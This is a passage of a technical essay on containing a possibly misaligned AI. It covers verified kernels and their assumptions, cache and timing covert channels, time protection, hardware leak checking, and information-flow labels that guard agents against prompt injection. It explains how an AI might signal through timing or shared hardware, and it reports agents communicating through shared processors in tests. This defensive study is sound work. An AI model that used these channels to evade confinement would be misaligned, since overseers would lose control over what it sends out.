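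Both faults were in parts of the system that the proofs assume to be correct, and the published assumptions covered both. The best answer to the sceptics is that auditors can use these assumptions to decide where to look, as the seL4 developers have done. They devoted version 16 largely to validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code. For version 17, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems they fixed.

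The most dangerous fault in the same July release notes let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program that manages it, run arbitrary code inside the kernel. It affected only unverified x86 configurations.

Attackers can also read a kernel proof's list of assumptions, and an AI that is good at finding bugs would probably start there. The list helps defenders most when an assumption concerns something small, such as 450 lines of assembly code that a team can check line by line. The assumption that the hardware is correct is harder to check because it covers an entire processor, whose design the manufacturer may keep secret. This assumption is the main concern when an AI is looking for a covert channel.

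A proof also protects against attacks that nobody anticipated. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* explains why with the example of a service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could insert code into the service could make it output zero, so a proof that every output is positive rules out every way of inserting code.

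This argument applies strongly to takeovers, because an attacker who controls a program can nearly always make it do something forbidden. It applies less strongly to leaks, and the essay mentions timing as something specification writers have overlooked.

### Proofs that AI writes

Proofs like seL4's are rare because they take so much labor, and AI may change that. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced one for the classification of finite simple groups, after 24 days of work by AI agents. The human proof of that theorem runs to about 15,000 pages. A kernel proof is also a long formal text that a checker accepts or rejects, so it would be surprising if such proofs kept requiring the 25 person-years that seL4's took.

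Proofs were already taking less work to produce. The share of Arm platforms for which seL4 has a proof rose from 13% to 90% in a year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), and one new platform needed no work from proof specialists. AI could also help maintain seL4's proofs, which are now well over a million lines long and can need repairs when the kernel changes.

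But mathematicians had already agreed on what those two theorems state. For a kernel, deciding what to prove is a large part of the work. Nickel automates the proofs, but its developers still spent most of their verification time working out which parts of the system each domain could observe. An AI could also suggest what each domain can observe, since a bad suggestion would only make Nickel's check fail. People would still have to decide on the policy and check that the specification includes everything a real call returns.

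A proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy. Isabelle accepts a theorem only if every step passes through a small core program, and anyone who doubts that core can run the finished proof through independently written checkers. So even an AI that wanted to escape could safely write the proof for the kernel that confines it, as long as people settle the theorem's statement first and then check the proof for skipped steps and new axioms. Isabelle lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place. The seL4 developers removed the last "sorry" from their kernel's correctness proof on 29 July 2009.

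No checker can detect that a specification describes the wrong thing. In mCertiKOS, an earlier verified kernel, the specification of the call that starts a new process treated loading the program as having no effect, but the real call allocated memory and used up the process's quota. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues had to change the design in their own version, NiKOS, to make the specification and the code agree. The simplification in mCertiKOS was honest, but an AI that wrote the specification could leave out an error code that the network's domain can read, and the checker would accept a valid proof even though the system leaks information.

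How much a reviewer has to read depends on the form of the theorem. In Nickel, the definition of which states look alike is only an aid to the proof, so a reviewer can ignore it and read the policy and the interface specification, 740 lines for NiStar. In seL4's nonleakage, that definition is part of the theorem. If the definition omits something a domain can observe, the theorem does not cover it, so reviewers have to check the definition against a specification of nearly 5,000 lines and a model of the processor.

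## Timing channels and the hardware beneath the proof

The processor model behind seL4's proofs has no clock. It follows the *instruction-set architecture*, the manufacturer's description of what each instruction does. When a program loads a number from memory, the architecture determines which number arrives but not how long it takes. On a real chip, the same load can be fast or slow depending on which programs ran earlier. Two runs can therefore match at every step of the model while a receiver with a clock can tell them apart. The confidentiality theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover this timing difference.

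Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, consider it infeasible to add exact timing to the model. Chip makers don't specify how the hidden parts of a processor affect its speed, and the time some instructions take can vary by orders of magnitude.

### What domains share inside a chip

A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When two programs share a cache, data loaded by one can push out the other's data, slowing the other program until it fetches that data again. Other components also speed up execution by storing traces of recent activity. A *branch predictor* guesses which way a program will go at its next decision, a *prefetcher* guesses which data it will need, and a *translation buffer* stores recent conversions between a program's addresses and physical locations in memory. Even simple processors have timing channels. *Microarchitectural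 Timing Channels and their Prevention*, by Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, demonstrated them on Ariane, a core that executes instructions strictly in order.

A core is one of the processing units on a chip. Each core has its own first-level caches, predictors and translation buffers, so programs that take turns on a core share these but normally don't use them at the same time. Larger caches further from the core may serve several cores at once. The connections between cores and memory store nothing, but their bandwidth is limited, so a program on one core can detect heavy use by a program on another.

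### Divide, reset and pad

*Time protection* is a set of operating system mechanisms that stop one domain from affecting another's timing. Ge and colleagues built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel divides hardware between domains where it can, resets the rest on every domain switch, and makes every switch take the same time.

They tested it on an Intel x86 processor and an Arm processor. One program sent random symbols while another recorded times, and the researchers estimated the mutual information between the symbols and the times in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per symbol. A finite sample gives an estimate above zero even when no channel exists, so they randomly reassigned the times to the symbols and repeated the calculation to see how high an estimate chance alone could produce.

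**Dividing the caches.** The operating system can usually divide an outer cache without special hardware, because a physical address determines which part of the cache can hold its data. Memory comes in fixed-size pages, and pages that compete for the same part of the cache have the same *colour*. If the cache has size S, a page has size P, and each item can go in any of w places, then

number of colours = S / (wP)

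With 4 KiB pages, the Arm processor's 1 MiB second-level cache (w = 16) has 16 colours. If the AI's memory uses eight of them and the network driver's uses the other eight, neither can push out the other's data. The Intel processor's 32 KiB first-level data cache (w = 8) has only one colour, so the system cannot divide it this way.

The kernel also has to be divided, because both domains call it. When only the programs' memory was coloured, a sender on the Intel processor could signal through its choice of system calls at 395 bits per second. Ge and colleagues gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory with that domain's colours, which nearly closed the channel.

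**Resetting the core.** At each domain switch, the kernel clears the first-level caches, the translation buffers and the branch predictors. The Intel processor had no instruction for clearing only the first-level caches, so the kernel filled them with its own data. This depends on undocumented assumptions about which entries the processor replaces. Resetting cannot help if two domains share a core simultaneously, which is possible with *hyperthreading*, where one core runs several programs at once. The operator must turn hyperthreading off or give all of a core's threads to one domain.

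**Padding the switch.** Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain changed more of its contents, because the processor must first write those changes back to memory. A sender can therefore signal through the length of the reset. This channel leaked 1.4 bits per switch on the Arm processor. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time after the timer signal to start the next domain.

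A sender might also start a device operation that finishes during the receiver's turn and interrupts it. The kernel therefore blocks all interrupts except the timer's and those that belong to the running domain. In the tests, this made the receiver's uninterrupted running time constant.

| Channel | Processor | Unprotected (millibits) | Protected (millibits) | Most that chance would explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
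| First-level data cache | Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level data cache | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Translation buffer | Intel | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch history | Intel | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Second-level cache | Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shared kernel code | Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Length of the reset, seen in the receiver's running time | Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

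The Intel second-level cache still leaked clearly. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, because turning it off cut the leak to 6.4 millibits, compared with the 4.1 millibits that chance would explain.

Ge and colleagues counted anything below one millibit as closed or negligible, which seems too lenient because a sender can keep transmitting for a long time. The test with kernel copies still showed 0.6 millibits per symbol, and chance would explain only 0.1. If this is a real leak, 500 symbols a second would carry 0.3 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. Some of the Arm tests were also too noisy to detect a small leak. When the receiver measured how long it was off the processor, the estimate after padding was 210 millibits, but chance could explain up to 237, so a channel of a fifth of a bit per switch could have gone unnoticed. As they acknowledge, sampled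 data can never prove that no leak exists.

The slowdown is modest. Clearing the first-level caches takes at most 27 microseconds on the Intel processor and 45 on the Arm one, and a turn typically lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. Clearing every cache on the Arm processor would take up to 1.15 milliseconds, more than a tenth of a 10-millisecond turn. With half the cache, most of the benchmark programs slowed by less than 2% on the Intel processor and less than 1% on the Arm, where the worst slowed by 6.5%. Some programs ran faster with protection when they shared a core with an attacker, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

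All this assumes that only one domain runs at a time, either on a single core or across all the cores together. Otherwise domains could signal through the memory bus, which time protection doesn't address.

### One-way messages that leak backwards

In the running example, the import station may send material to the AI, but the AI may not influence the import station. Under seL4's theorem, the import station can notify the AI without learning whether the AI was waiting. If it has a clock, it might still find out. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, point out that the kernel must write to the receiver's memory to deliver a notification. The time this takes depends on the receiver's part of the cache, and the sender can measure it by timing its own call. Padding the call would not be enough, because the addresses the kernel uses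 also depend on the receiver and leave traces in the first-level cache.

Shared memory has the same weakness. If the AI merely reads a page that the import station wrote, it can push parts of that page out of the cache and slow the import station's next access. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) compares several remedies. Copying the data between separate pages during the domain switch closes the channel but adds about 19 to 34% overhead per page. Reserving some colours for shared pages leaves fewer for other uses, and typical Arm boards have only 16. Reloading the shared data on each switch still leaks if there is too much of it. The seL4 researchers are now working with Cheshire, an experimental platform that lets the system divide the outer cache and clear it part by part. For an import station that delivers text, the overhead of copying is probably acceptable.

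A gateway can also leak information through the time it takes to approve a message. Heiser and colleagues propose that the operating system deliver the result at a time fixed in advance, late enough for the slowest case. Other tasks on the high side can run during the wait, provided they stop early enough for the result to be delivered on time.

### A proof that treats time as unknown

Heiser and colleagues proposed a way to prove time protection without knowing how long anything takes. Let h be all the hardware state that affects the duration of a domain's next step. Then

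duration = f(h)

where f is some fixed function that nobody has to know. If h is the same in two runs, f(h) is the same in both, whatever f may be. The prover therefore only has to show that h does not depend on the other domain. This turns a question about time into one about stored values, which existing proof methods can handle.

There are three cases for a step of the network driver's domain, N, on a machine it shares with the AI:

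- *An ordinary instruction.* Its duration depends on cache entries for N's own code and data. The outer cache holds these in N's colours, where the AI cannot disturb them. The kernel reset the core's own state before N's turn, and only N has used it since.
- *A system call.* N's copy of the kernel is also in N's colours. A little kernel data remains common to all domains, and the prover must show that its state in the cache does not depend on what the AI did.
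- *The timer signal that ends a turn.* The kernel pads the switch, so the next domain starts at a fixed time.

The argument holds only if the hardware provides ways to divide or reset the state, those mechanisms work, and together they cover everything that affects timing.

In 2023, Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, turned this outline into a machine-checked theorem. Their model adds a clock, a resettable part and a divisible part to the machine's state. The running domain can see the clock, all the resettable state and its own share of the divisible state. A domain switch clears the parts of the outer cache that shared kernel data may affect, resets the core, and changes the running domain. It then waits until

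T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃

T₀ is when the timer signal is due, w₀ is the longest that another interrupt can delay it, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the longest times the three operations can take. Suppose w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 10, 5, 20 and 5 microseconds. If the work finishes after 12 microseconds in one run and 37 in another, the next domain starts 40 microseconds after T₀ in both. The guarantee fails if an operation exceeds its limit.

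The theorem also needed a new security property. In seL4's nonleakage, an arrow from v to u permits u to learn anything that v can see. Once the model includes caches, v can see cache state, so every permitted message would also permit a covert flow through the cache. Sison and colleagues therefore specify exactly which memory v may send to u. For any observer u and any reachable states s and t, their property requires:

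if s and t agree on the scheduler's state, on what u can see, and on what the running domain may send u, then s′ ~ᵤ t′

Here s′ and t′ are the states after the next step that u can observe. Everything another domain does between two messages to u counts as one step, so u cannot learn how many instructions that domain ran. The model and its proofs take about 7,900 lines. They apply to a generic operating system, so applying the result to a real kernel requires a proof that the kernel fits the model.

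### How far the seL4 proof had got by 2026

The first problem Buckley and colleagues faced with seL4 was that the order in which the kernel accesses memory affects the cache, but compilers and processors may both change that order. They therefore collect the *touched addresses*, meaning every address the kernel might use during a domain's turn, instead of tracking the exact order. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses to those addresses. The set may include addresses the kernel never uses, as long as all of them belong to the running domain.

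A theorem establishes that, on hardware that meets the theorem's requirements, a kernel provides time protection if it keeps the addresses accessed within the running domain's memory, satisfies a slightly stronger version of seL4's confidentiality property, and switches domains correctly.

The attempt at a proof exposed a mistake in the original design. Ge and colleagues had tried to put shared kernel data into a known cache state by having the kernel load it all each time it switched domains. Buckley and colleagues concluded that ordinary reads and writes can't do this reliably without knowing how the processor chooses which cache entries to replace. They found that domains need to share almost none of this data, and that the kernel always uses the rest in the same order. On an open-source core, measured leakage through the kernel's code fell from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, which is small enough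 to be explained by chance.

Fitting the method into seL4's existing proofs was much harder. Recording each address the kernel touches changes the model's state even when the kernel only reads, and many older proofs assume that reads leave the state unchanged. Sison reports that more than 685 places in those proofs were still broken after the team had repaired others. According to Trustworthy Systems, the project also lost its funding and was on hold until a German government agency backed a restart in January 2025.

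The new approach gives each domain a fixed set of addresses. In a 2025 thesis, Nair worked on proving that kernel objects accessible to a domain refer only to memory that the domain may access. In September 2026, the team was still extending this proof across seL4's abstract specification. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang demonstrated a method for the next stage on a small part of the kernel.

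seL4 therefore has no finished proof of time protection. The planned theorem covers a single core and domains that never communicate, with one-way messages to follow. In April 2024, Heiser described time protection on the seL4 mailing list (2024) as experimental and absent from the main version of the kernel. Padding also requires a reliable limit on how long kernel operations can take, and Sillitoe and colleagues are redoing that analysis for seL4. AI might speed up the repair of hundreds of broken proofs, but the theorem would still need a chip that meets its assumptions.

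### Processors that can clear their hidden state

A *hardware–software contract* lists what software may rely on the processor to do. The instruction-set architecture is such a contract, but it omits timing. Heiser and colleagues want an extended contract under which the operating system can divide or reset every shared component that affects timing. Buckley and colleagues add more precise conditions. For example, the time needed to reset a core must depend only on that core's state and have a known maximum.

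The Intel and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues examined did not meet such a contract. Researchers at ETH Zurich and UNSW Sydney then designed an instruction called *fence.t* for RISC-V, an openly published architecture. It resets all the core's hidden state and can wait until a specified minimum time has passed. On the Ariane processor core, now called CVA6, it closed every timing channel the researchers knew of. According to Buckley and colleagues, it added 0.4% to the chip area and took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache alone.

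Ariane is a simple core, and faster processors hold far more hidden state because they work on many instructions at once and out of order. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the instruction for the OpenC910, an out-of-order core, with help from software, and performance fell by 1.0%. This is good evidence that speed isn't the main obstacle. The main obstacle may be adoption, because a RISC-V task group is still considering whether to add the instruction to the architecture, and a server operator can't add it to an existing chip.

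If a reset instruction misses one component, a channel stays open. The kernel proof cannot reveal this because it assumes the reset is complete, so the company PlanV plans to verify the hardware implementation of fence.t.

### Checking a chip design for leaks

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language before anyone manufactures it. The description includes the caches and predictors and determines what happens on every clock tick, so a difference in timing appears as an ordinary difference in values.

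*Gate-level tracking*, which Tiwari and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives every wire an extra bit that records whether secret data may have affected it. Suppose a gate outputs 1 only if inputs a and b are both 1, and let a* and b* be 1 if the corresponding input is secret. The output's label is

a*b* ∨ a*b ∨ ab*

where ∨ means "or". If a is secret and b is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever a may be, and the formula correctly labels it public. A cruder rule would label it secret, and soon almost everything on the chip would be secret. Even with the precise rule, a jump that depends on secret data makes the timing of every later instruction secret. The first processor built this way therefore had no ordinary conditional jumps and allowed only loops of fixed length. By 2011, the researchers had designed a more usable processor along with a small kernel, and checked the two together.

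SecVerilog, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2015, moves the check to design time. Engineers write labels into the hardware description, and the tool rejects any design in which secret data could affect a public signal's value or the timing of its changes. A label can depend on a value, so one register may belong to different domains at different times. Zhang and colleagues proved that accepted designs satisfy a form of noninterference that includes timing, and used the language to build a MIPS processor with its caches. A 2017 project verified a simplified multicore version of Arm's TrustZone, which separates trusted from ordinary software, and showed that the labels could expose several kinds of flaw known from commercial processors. The main drawback is the work of writing the labels.

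*Unique program execution checking* is a form of self-composition. A solver compares two copies of a processor that run the same program and differ only in a secret the program may not read. If the secret can change anything the program observes, including its timing, the solver finds an example. The method needs no labels on individual wires. In 2019, Fadiheh and colleagues applied it to variants of Rocket, an open-source in-order processor, and found that a small design change could open a covert channel without changing any program's results, so ordinary tests of correctness would have missed it. The team later found vulnerabilities in BOOM, an out-of-order processor.

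That check protects a secret from a program that tries to learn it. For an AI that may be signalling, it is more useful to check what one domain can leave behind for the next. AutoCC, a 2023 tool from Orenes-Vera and colleagues, searches a design for any state that survives a switch and can change how the next program runs. It found both known and previously unknown channels in tests on two RISC-V cores and two accelerators. It could also test whether an instruction like fence.t fails to clear any of this state.

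All these methods need the processor's design, which makers of commercial processors rarely publish. They also check the design, not the finished chip. An outside developer can use them on an open-source core used in a gateway, but has to take a server processor largely on trust.

### Accelerators, memory buses and storage

Large AI models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors, for which comparable proofs are scarce. Dividing and resetting these chips has already proved unreliable. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported that an Nvidia feature meant to divide a graphics processor's whole memory system left one translation buffer shared, through which separated programs could communicate. In January 2024, Trail of Bits reported that some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a fast local memory between programs, so one program could recover parts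 of a language model's answers to another user. This was a storage channel, so a complete reset would have closed it without padding.

Accelerators should make it easier to set a time limit for padding, because multiplying two large tables of numbers takes about the same number of steps whatever the numbers are. Groq's accelerators are more predictable still, since they have no ordinary caches and the compiler schedules each operation in advance. But running time can still vary, because the length of an answer depends on what the AI writes and a chip that gets hot may slow down.

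The bus between processors and memory is a problem because it has nothing to reset. Intel has a feature that limits each core's share of memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues judged it too approximate to stop covert channels. A memory controller could give each domain fixed time slots, which wastes any the domain doesn't use. Alternatively, the whole machine can run one domain at a time, as time protection requires, but then expensive accelerators would sit idle while a network driver runs.

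A disk has its own memory, queue and control software, and a solid-state drive also reorganises its contents in the background. Clearing the processor's caches affects none of this. Giving each domain separate files doesn't stop one domain's writes from delaying another's reads, so it is safer for two domains not to share a drive if information must not flow from one to the other.

In the running example, the policy lets information flow freely within a domain, so the developer doesn't have to close channels inside the accelerators if the accelerators belong entirely to the AI's domain. In that case, the network driver, the import station and the gateway must not share any accelerators, memory or drives with the AI.

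### A machine for each domain

The blunt alternative to time protection is to give each domain its own computer, the arrangement that a separation kernel imitates. The AI and the network driver then share no cache, predictor or memory bus, so nobody needs to know how those components work. Separate computers would also remove the shared processors through which OpenAI's agents communicated in the October 2026 tests.

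Cost is a weak objection to separate hardware when the AI already needs at least one whole server. Separate small computers for the network driver, the import station and the gateway would cost little by comparison. The objection is stronger for a cloud company, which depends on sharing each machine among many customers, or for a developer who wants to isolate thousands of short-lived agents from each other.

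Separate machines can still send signals through a shared network switch, storage server or power supply. The cables that the policy permits can also leak information. If the import station waits for the AI's machine to confirm each delivery, it can detect from the timing of the confirmations when that machine was busy. Heat, sound, power use and radio emissions can carry signals too, and time protection doesn't cover them either. Buckley and colleagues note that exploiting these channels generally requires physical access or proximity. A data centre may provide that proximity, so the network driver's computer should not be in the same rack as the AI.

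Separate machines are the better choice today for the boundary between the AI and the network. They let people inspect a shorter list of cables and shared equipment instead of relying on an unfinished proof about a processor's hidden state. Time protection is more useful where domains must share a processor, such as when the import station and the gateway run on one small board.

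## Labels that follow data through programs and AI agents

Verified kernels and separate machines keep whole domains apart, but they can't distinguish a private file from a public web page once the same program has read both. To let that program release only the public data, a developer has to track data inside it by labelling each value and working out how labels combine. Researchers first did this for ordinary programs and have recently applied the method to AI agents.

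### A type system for secrets

Compilers check types, for instance to stop a program from adding a number to a name. A *security type system* checks labels in the same way. In 1996, Volpano, Smith and Irvine were the first to prove that such a system guarantees noninterference for a language with ordinary variables and assignments.

Suppose every variable is either low or high. An expression is low if it uses only low variables, and otherwise high. Write c : τ cmd if command c changes only variables labelled τ or above. The two central rules are:

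*Assignment.* If x has label τ and e has label τ or below, then (x := e) : τ cmd.

The conditional (if e then c₁ else c₂) has type τ cmd when e has label τ or below and both c₁ and c₂ have type τ cmd.

A high command also counts as a low one, because it changes nothing below low, but a low command never counts as high. The assignment rule stops a program from copying a high value into a low variable. The branching rule is needed because a command inside a branch runs only when the condition has a certain value, so whatever it changes reveals something about the condition.

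In the following program, h is a secret bit, and t and y are public.

| Line | If h = 0 | If h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. t := 1 | t is 1 | t is 1 |
| 2. y := 1 | y is 1 | y is 1 |
| 3. if h = 1 then t := 0 | t stays 1 | t becomes 0 |
| 4. if t = 1 then y := 0 | y becomes 0 | y stays 1 |

At the end, y equals h, although the program assigned only constants. Researchers call this an *implicit flow*, and Denning and Denning's two-line example also contained one. The type checker rejects line 3 because its condition is high and t is low. If the programmer declares t high, line 3 passes but line 4 fails, because its condition is now high and y is low. The checker therefore rejects the program whatever label t has, as long as y stays low.

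The proof compares two runs that start with the same low values. A low condition has the same value in both runs, so both take the same branch. If the condition is high, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch changes a low variable. By induction over the program, the low values still match at the end if both runs finish, so the guarantee is termination-insensitive.

The checker also rejects harmless programs, such as one that sets y to 0 in both branches of a test on h. Self-composition, which compares two copies of a program, would accept that program because y always ends up the same. But self-composition requires analyzing what the copies compute, whereas a type checker needs only one pass over the program.

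### Leaks from the branch not taken

*Taint tracking* attaches labels to values while a program runs. It needs no analysis beforehand, which is convenient when an AI writes the program on the spot.

The simplest trackers follow only copying and calculation, so in the four-line program they would leave both t and y public. A more careful tracker also raises the label of any variable that the program changes inside a secret branch. If h is 1, it marks t as secret at line 3, but line 4 doesn't change y, so y remains public. If h is 0, line 3 changes nothing, so t remains public and the tracker treats line 4 as a public branch. The tracker labels y public in both runs, even though y reveals h. It misses the leak because part of the information comes from an assignment that didn't happen.

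A stricter tracker can stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The run with h = 1 then halts at line 3, and the run with h = 0 finishes. An observer can't learn h from y, but can still learn it from whether the program finishes.

### Everything the model has read

Nobody can type-check a language model this way, because any word in its input may affect any word in its output. Microsoft's FIDES system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read in the conversation. FIDES is mainly meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or email and an agent that was only supposed to read the text obeys them.

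Each FIDES label has two parts: who may read the data, and whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both sources were. Consider a short session:

| Step | What the agent does | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the user's request | Trusted; anyone may read |
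| 2 | Reads a public web page | Untrusted; anyone may read |
| 3 | Reads a private file | Untrusted; only Ann and Ben may read |
| 4 | Tries to send a message to Carol | FIDES refuses the call |

FIDES checks the policy just before each tool call. A confidentiality policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. Carol isn't one, so the policy blocks the message to her even if it says only "good morning", because the check depends on the message's label. An integrity policy permits important actions only if trusted data alone led to them. Under that policy, the agent could not even write to Ann after step 2, because the web page might have contained instructions.

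If every result went straight into the conversation, the conversation's label would soon become too strict for the agent to do much. If a result would raise the label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can fetch three emails and pass them to another tool without reading them. If the task depends on the contents, the planner can read the variable, which makes the conversation's label stricter, or query a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. The label also records the form of the answer, so a policy can allow a yes or no but block free text.

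FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent's tasks. With OpenAI's o1 model and the policies enforced, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner that had labels but no variables.

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model writes a program from the user's request, an interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and policies written in Python check that record at every tool call. An instruction planted in the text can change a value but cannot give the privileged model new instructions.

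*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, so it can miss the flow in the four-line program. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that restarts the interpreter after a failure. Whether the policy stopped an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

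### Checking the plan, the shell and the harness

One way to cover both branches is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan in a small language before any tool runs. If a condition depends on secret or untrusted data, the checker applies the condition's label to every step in both branches, much as Volpano, Smith and Irvine's branching rule does. The checker would therefore reject the four-line program.

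SPA also handles agents that remember earlier requests. A user might ask for an invoice on Monday and tell the agent to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of it, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot affect the new plan. But the account number in the invoice is still untrusted, so a strict policy may block the payment even if the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss of usefulness to cases like this, where a legitimate action depends on outside data.

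A plan is harder to check if it includes *shell* commands, which can start other programs, open files and contact servers in ways that nobody can reliably predict. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore watch what each command does. Their shell, Flowsh, gives a command c the label

label(c) = conversation ⊕ arguments ⊕ files opened ⊕ servers contacted

where each term stands for the combined labels of those items. Flowsh keeps the command's file changes in a separate layer and applies them after it finishes, if the policy or the user allows them. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending information. Labels stay with files after a session ends.

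Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox in which a person had to approve every call that the sandbox could not guarantee to be safe. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. Reducing the number of approval requests matters because people tire of them. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

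In their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang single out Garby and colleagues' LLMbda for its machine-checked noninterference results. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents that labels every value and the conversation. The interpreter that calls the model is written in the proof assistant Lean, and the noninterference theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run.

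Because a model's replies are random, the theorem is about probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q in each. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and whatever is missing is the chance that the run never finishes. The theorem guarantees that some function ω satisfies

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

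Suppose the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 under one secret, and with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 under another. Setting ω to 0.5 for both outcomes works, because the total is 1. If the second secret gave 0.2 and 0.7 instead, ω would have to total at least 1.2, so the theorem rules out such a program. If both runs always finish, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average chance of not finishing.

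Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language. If a plan fails after reading untrusted data, the next attempt inherits the untrusted label, so Randori tests each plan with simulated tools before running it with the real ones. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures occurred in a version whose generated code can mark untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that marking data this way cannot expose secrets.

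| System and test | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA, AgentDojo tasks spread over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Flowsh, office tasks without human approval | 94.1% (permissive sandbox) | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking tasks | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
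| Randori, AgentDojo banking tasks | Always on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two banking rows, which both use OpenAI's GPT-5.2, are directly comparable. Randori completes far more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and each completion rate is based on just 48 runs of 16 tasks. The table is better evidence that labels stop planted instructions but often make the agent much less useful.

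### Label creep

*Label creep* causes much of this problem. A conversation's label can become stricter but never looser, so one private file can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. Agents that exchange messages also pass the restriction to each other.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread without running any language models. They represented a task as a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and distributed the calls among agents in various network layouts. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent takes on this label when it makes such a call or handles a message that carries the label, and keeps it for the rest of the task. The main measure is

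utility loss = tool calls made in a sensitive state or introducing a sensitive label / all tool calls

*Excess loss* is the difference between this figure and the loss in an ideal layout, where two agents are directly linked exactly when one needs the other's results. To estimate roughly how much work enforcement would take, Gregory and colleagues counted the links that would need monitoring.

Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. With five agents and four sensitive calls, excess loss was about 5 percentage points in a star (where messages pass through a central agent), 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. There was no excess loss when every pair of agents had a direct link, because no intermediate agent picked up the label while forwarding a message. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between utility loss and *density*, the share of possible links that exist, reached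 −0.96, meaning that denser layouts almost always lost less utility.

The correlation is strong, but the differences above were only a few points, so it doesn't show that the layout has a large effect. The measure also counts calls that a policy might block, not tasks that fail. Still, the simulation does show that even the ideal layout doesn't stop labels from spreading.

Using more agents reduced the loss, since each has a separate memory, but linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. For example, one agent could handle all the banking data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers will also need declassification, which their simulation left out.

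Other remedies change how the agent plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies. The planner must justify reading a hidden variable before it does so, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify private data in the same general way, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

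Costa and colleagues mention a method that looks for the messages that influenced a reply, then has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label because the model no longer sees the other messages. But if the model may be signalling, the choice of which messages to keep could depend on the ones left out.

### When the planner is the sender

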